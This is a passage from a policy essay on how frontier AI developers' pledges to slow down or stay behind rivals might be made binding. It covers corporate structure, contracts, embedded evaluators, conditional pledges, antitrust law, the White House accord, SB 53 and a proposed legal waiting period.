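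A signal is also less convincing if the sender profits from it. Scientific American reported that some researchers were wary when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, because the company had confidentially filed to sell shares days before and had recently raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Skeptics thought that announcements about dangerously powerful AI could be business strategy. Withholding Claude Mythos was similarly ambiguous, since it cost Anthropic sales but also advertised the model's capabilities.

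Beyond reputation, the law gives a developer some reason to announce that it is dropping a pledge, but no reason to keep the pledge. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. Such a suit depends on whether a statement was false or misleading when the company made it. A pledge that managers made sincerely and later dropped doesn't meet that test, but a company that kept repeating the pledge after deciding to drop it would face greater legal risk. That risk is a reason to announce a change of policy, which is what Anthropic's critics wanted in 2024.

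### Public benefit status and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's corporate structure gives people without a financial stake some power over the company. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, the company must balance profit against other interests. This protects managers who want to keep a costly pledge, because a stockholder can't easily sue them for giving up revenue.

Delaware's public benefit corporation law does little to force unwilling managers to keep a pledge. Directors must balance profit against other interests, but only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, not rivals or the public. Those stockholders need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of ordinary sound judgment could approve. A board could defend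 almost any model launch under that standard.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, has more direct power. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares except a special class of stock, which lets them elect one director at first and eventually a majority of the board. The company must also give them notice of certain major decisions. The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

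In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, doubted that the Trust could stand up to investors. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental design, but had published neither the full agreement nor the size of the majority. If the founders' narrow majority of stockholder votes counts toward changing the Trust, nobody can weaken it without them, and they would already hold more than half the votes needed to do so. That would give managers whom the Trust is meant to restrain much of the power to weaken it.

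The Trust is also poorly suited to enforcing a pledge to follow, because it determines who chooses directors. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the Trust's stated purpose mentions staying behind a rival. The trustees could elect a board that favored restraint, and that board could replace the chief executive, but the trustees cannot order the company to delay a model. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by writing a limit on new models into its certificate of incorporation and requiring the trustees' consent to change that limit.

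Even a clear legal power can fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Trustees who tried to enforce a costly pledge at Anthropic would need the support of enough staff to keep the company running.

### How Microsoft came to be second, and stopped

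Microsoft was once bound by a stronger commitment than any Anthropic has made. Its agreement with OpenAI reportedly barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until 2030 and limited the size of the models it could train, measured in computing operations. In return for its investment, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described the restrictions to reporters in November 2025, after they had ended.

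Seven months earlier, in an April 2025 interview with CNBC, he had explained Microsoft's position quite differently. He said its strategy was to "play a very tight second" because building the most advanced models was so expensive, and that waiting three to six months for someone else to go first made it cheaper to build a model for a particular use. He also said Microsoft needed to become self-sufficient in AI in the long run.

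An outsider listening to that interview would have thought Microsoft was following by choice. Saving money may well have been a real reason, but the contract would have kept the company from leading even if Suleyman had wanted to. Following was also unusually comfortable for Microsoft because it could sell customers the leader's models while its own were weaker. Its own models were not a close second. In August 2025 it released a preview of its first large in-house language model, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips, which entered a popular preference ranking in 13th place.

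The restrictions on Microsoft ended on October 28, 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. In the settlement, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft still faced a narrower limit if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before an expert panel had confirmed that anyone had reached it. The models would have to stay below a computing threshold, though that threshold was far above the size of any leading model at the time.

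Nine days later, Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. By February 2026 he was telling the *Financial Times* that the company needed its own models at the absolute frontier. Nothing suggests that Microsoft saw second place as good for safety or business once it had another option.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train its own models, met most of the four tests until OpenAI agreed to lift the cap. It bound training and not just release. It gave a rich and well-informed competitor a reason to watch for breaches, and Microsoft could have lost access to the best models in the world if it broke the terms. The cap kept one of the world's richest companies from competing for first place with its own models, though it wasn't quite a pledge to follow, because it was fixed and didn't rise as rivals advanced.

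If a rival can waive a developer's pledge, a larger penalty won't make the pledge binding. Suppose a developer has promised a rival that it will not go first, or else pay it $10 billion. Going first would now earn the developer $4 billion and cost the rival $1 billion in lost sales. The developer won't break the contract, but it can offer the rival $2 billion to cancel it, which leaves both of them better off. Raising the penalty to $100 billion changes nothing, because the developer never has to pay it. The public might lose a great deal from the cancellation, but has no say in it.

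Giving several rivals a veto over any waiver would make the pledge harder to escape. If going first were worth $4 billion to the developer but each of five rivals would lose $1 billion, the developer would have to pay more than $5 billion to buy them all out, which is more than it would gain. The developer could also promise to pay a penalty for breaking the pledge to a charity whose rules forbid it to sell a waiver. However, American courts generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the other party's loss, and a charity loses no money when a model comes out early. The developer would therefore probably have to hand over the money in advance, with instructions to return it only if the pledge was kept, and add to it as the business grew.

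### Evaluators inside the company

These arrangements work only if someone can tell when the developer has broken its word. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators from organizations such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace.

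Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants the law to require every frontier developer to admit them. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor OpenAI's similar promise gives evaluators the power to stop anything, and because both are voluntary, either company could ask the evaluators to leave.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Those supervisors have legal powers, and the bank cannot dismiss them. But the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed serious problems but had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators without such powers depend even more on being able to publish what they find. If a developer can redact their report, as companies could with METR's earlier one, it can hide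 a breach.

Evaluators could probably confirm a delay in training. Pretraining a frontier model uses a huge number of chips for weeks, and the computers record which jobs they run. An evaluator could check whether Anthropic did such a run between November and January, and could read planning documents written before the announcement to see whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November. That would help test the suspicion that Anthropic had nothing ready to pretrain. A run on rented computers elsewhere would be harder to find, but many employees would know about it.

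Confirming that a company had delayed pretraining would not show how much progress it had given up, because other research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported a modeling estimate that a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

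Evaluators would find it much harder to confirm that a developer was behind its rivals' unreleased models. An evaluator who works only inside Anthropic cannot see OpenAI's unreleased models. One organization would have to run the same tests on every leading developer's best internal model and have permission to compare the results. METR has tested internal models from four companies but tried to avoid comparing them.

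An evaluator could limit what leaks by telling a developer before each launch only whether some other developer already has a model at least as capable. But even that answer is commercially valuable, because the developer would learn either that it leads or that a rival has a model at least as good, perhaps unreleased. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close can make a team cut its precautions. An evaluator could avoid much of this by comparing new models only with released ones, but it would then be enforcing a pledge about only the public frontier, which outsiders can already roughly check.

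### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that fears being left behind can promise to hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. Lotz reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. A conditional pledge removes most of that disadvantage, because the developer never has to hold back alone.

Suppose two developers each earn 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it earns nothing and the other earns 4. Neither will hold back alone, because racing pays more whatever the other does. If both sign a binding promise to hold back as long as the other does, they will either both hold back or both race, and each earns more if they hold back. Signing is also safe, because a developer whose rival refuses to sign is free to race.

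Without a court to enforce the promise, each developer has to consider whether the other might cheat. Suppose a developer that cheats secretly gains 1 unit of benefit a month until the other finds out. After that both race, and the cheater gets 2 units a month less than if both had kept the promise. If the arrangement would otherwise last a year, the cheater comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. If both expect the race to be over in three months, the cheater benefits after only two. A conditional pledge therefore needs faster detection as developers come to believe that a decisive breakthrough is near.

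Gan reaches a related conclusion about a pause between two countries. Each must be able to catch the other cheating early enough to respond, and the pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. With his assumed numbers, cooperation stops being worthwhile once a country could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier in less than about seven months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the possible pause from about 19 months to 32, while doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. This would make a similar pause harder for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are more closely matched than the countries in his scenario.

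A conditional pledge among researchers would work on the same principle without needing their employers' consent. Each researcher would promise to stop work on new capabilities once, say, 60% of the researchers at every leading developer had promised the same. Nobody would give up a job or unvested shares until enough colleagues had joined for the sacrifice to have an effect. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then, so signing early would not endanger anyone's career.

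More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) statement, though it does not commit them to stopping. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that developers may need ways to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A conditional pledge is meant for people unwilling to stop alone. But a pledge among researchers becomes weaker as models take over their work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a company might keep advancing for some time after many of its researchers stopped.

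### What antitrust law allows

AI companies that agree with each other to hold back may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing those effects, and a promise to delay better products looks a lot like a restriction of output. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases.

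Felstead applies this law to coordinated pausing, Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which one developer's failed safety test leads the others to pause too. All of them would stop developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research while someone investigated the danger. They would resume once they had met set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange it:

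- If each company pauses voluntarily, without any express or implied agreement, there is little risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because a court could treat the contract as a restriction of output.
- If each company separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, the result may still work like a joint restriction. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for the more lenient rule of reason.
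- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A non-advancement pledge by one company falls under the first case. A conditional pledge is legally riskier, since "we will hold back if you do" is an offer, and a rival's public acceptance could complete an agreement. Two companies that agreed which of them would lead would take an even greater risk. The legal risk is therefore lowest for a one-company pledge, which is the easiest to break, and highest for the kind of pledge that developers would have the best reasons to keep.

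OpenAI has promised to assist a rival that comes close to AGI. According to Felstead, a promise only to stop competing might legally count as a unilateral decision, but a promise to assist a rival could count as an agreement because it presumably requires the rival's consent.

Current law allows some cooperation, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. But companies can be more cautious than the law requires, because even an investigation is expensive and they can't be sure how a court would rule. Felstead proposes official guidance and legislation modeled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Amodei conceded in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

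### What governments have asked for so far

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those who signed the employees' request for government help with pacing. The statement doesn't commit any of them to a pace of development or a position relative to competitors, and a signer could later oppose a particular limit without breaking a promise.

On September 29, the White House got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord has four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent board members. It mentions future laws or regulations but gives no details. Amodei told reporters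 that it was only "a start". Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors, and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

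The accord also lets each company choose and pay the people who check it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair. An auditor who depends on a developer for future business has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Since the accord doesn't mention anyone's position in the race, even a perfect audit would not show whether a developer had kept a pledge to follow.

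A California law can already give a written promise some legal force. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer wrote a non-advancement pledge into that framework, ignoring the pledge could be a violation. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The developer may also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

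### A legal speed limit

Amodei's proposal for a waiting period would go further than any of these. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days by law before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait is meant to keep AI from building better AI faster than people can follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small, voluntary version of the same rule.

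The delay would be useful but modest. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day one. Both estimates rely on the same group's modeling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

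Gould and Bostock say the delay is so short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei's proposed minimum would therefore provide about four months, far less than the extra year or two he had in mind in September.

A waiting period mainly limits speed, but it could also change who leads, depending on its wording. Suppose the leader finishes a model on January 1 and a rival matches it on March 1. If every developer must wait 60 days before using each major new model, the leader keeps its two-month advantage. If the rule covers only models more capable than any existing one, the leader can start using its model on March 2, but the rival can start on March 1 because its model only matches the leader's. The second version would make following more attractive without requiring it, but an official would have to know about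 every company's unreleased models.

The main bills in Congress take other approaches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

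| Measure | What it binds | Who can waive it | Who would detect a breach | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls and audits | Each company | Auditors the company hires | Bad publicity |
| SB 53 | The developer's own framework | The developer, by publishing a revision | The state and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Amodei's waiting period | Speed, and position under some wordings | Congress | Embedded evaluators | Not specified |
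| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | The regulator, by approving the model | Anyone, after a release | Not described by Transformer |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety and possibly speed | The government | Government evaluators | Possible blocking of the model, and liability for harm |

None of these measures would require a developer to stay behind a rival. A government that wants less danger has little reason to care which company causes it, and a law assigning second place to one company would protect whichever company was in first. Amodei also supports bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which Mowshowitz tentatively endorses. Those bills would affect developers' relative positions, but by holding China back rather than by making an American developer follow.

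Microsoft has proposed a rule that would make it less profitable to go first. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should have to test "frontier-defining models" before release, because such models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks. If weaker models faced lighter checks, a three-month government test would cost the leader three months of sales, while a developer with a slightly less capable model could start selling immediately. A developer that had pledged to follow would then give up less by keeping its word, and would not need to trust its rivals to do the same.
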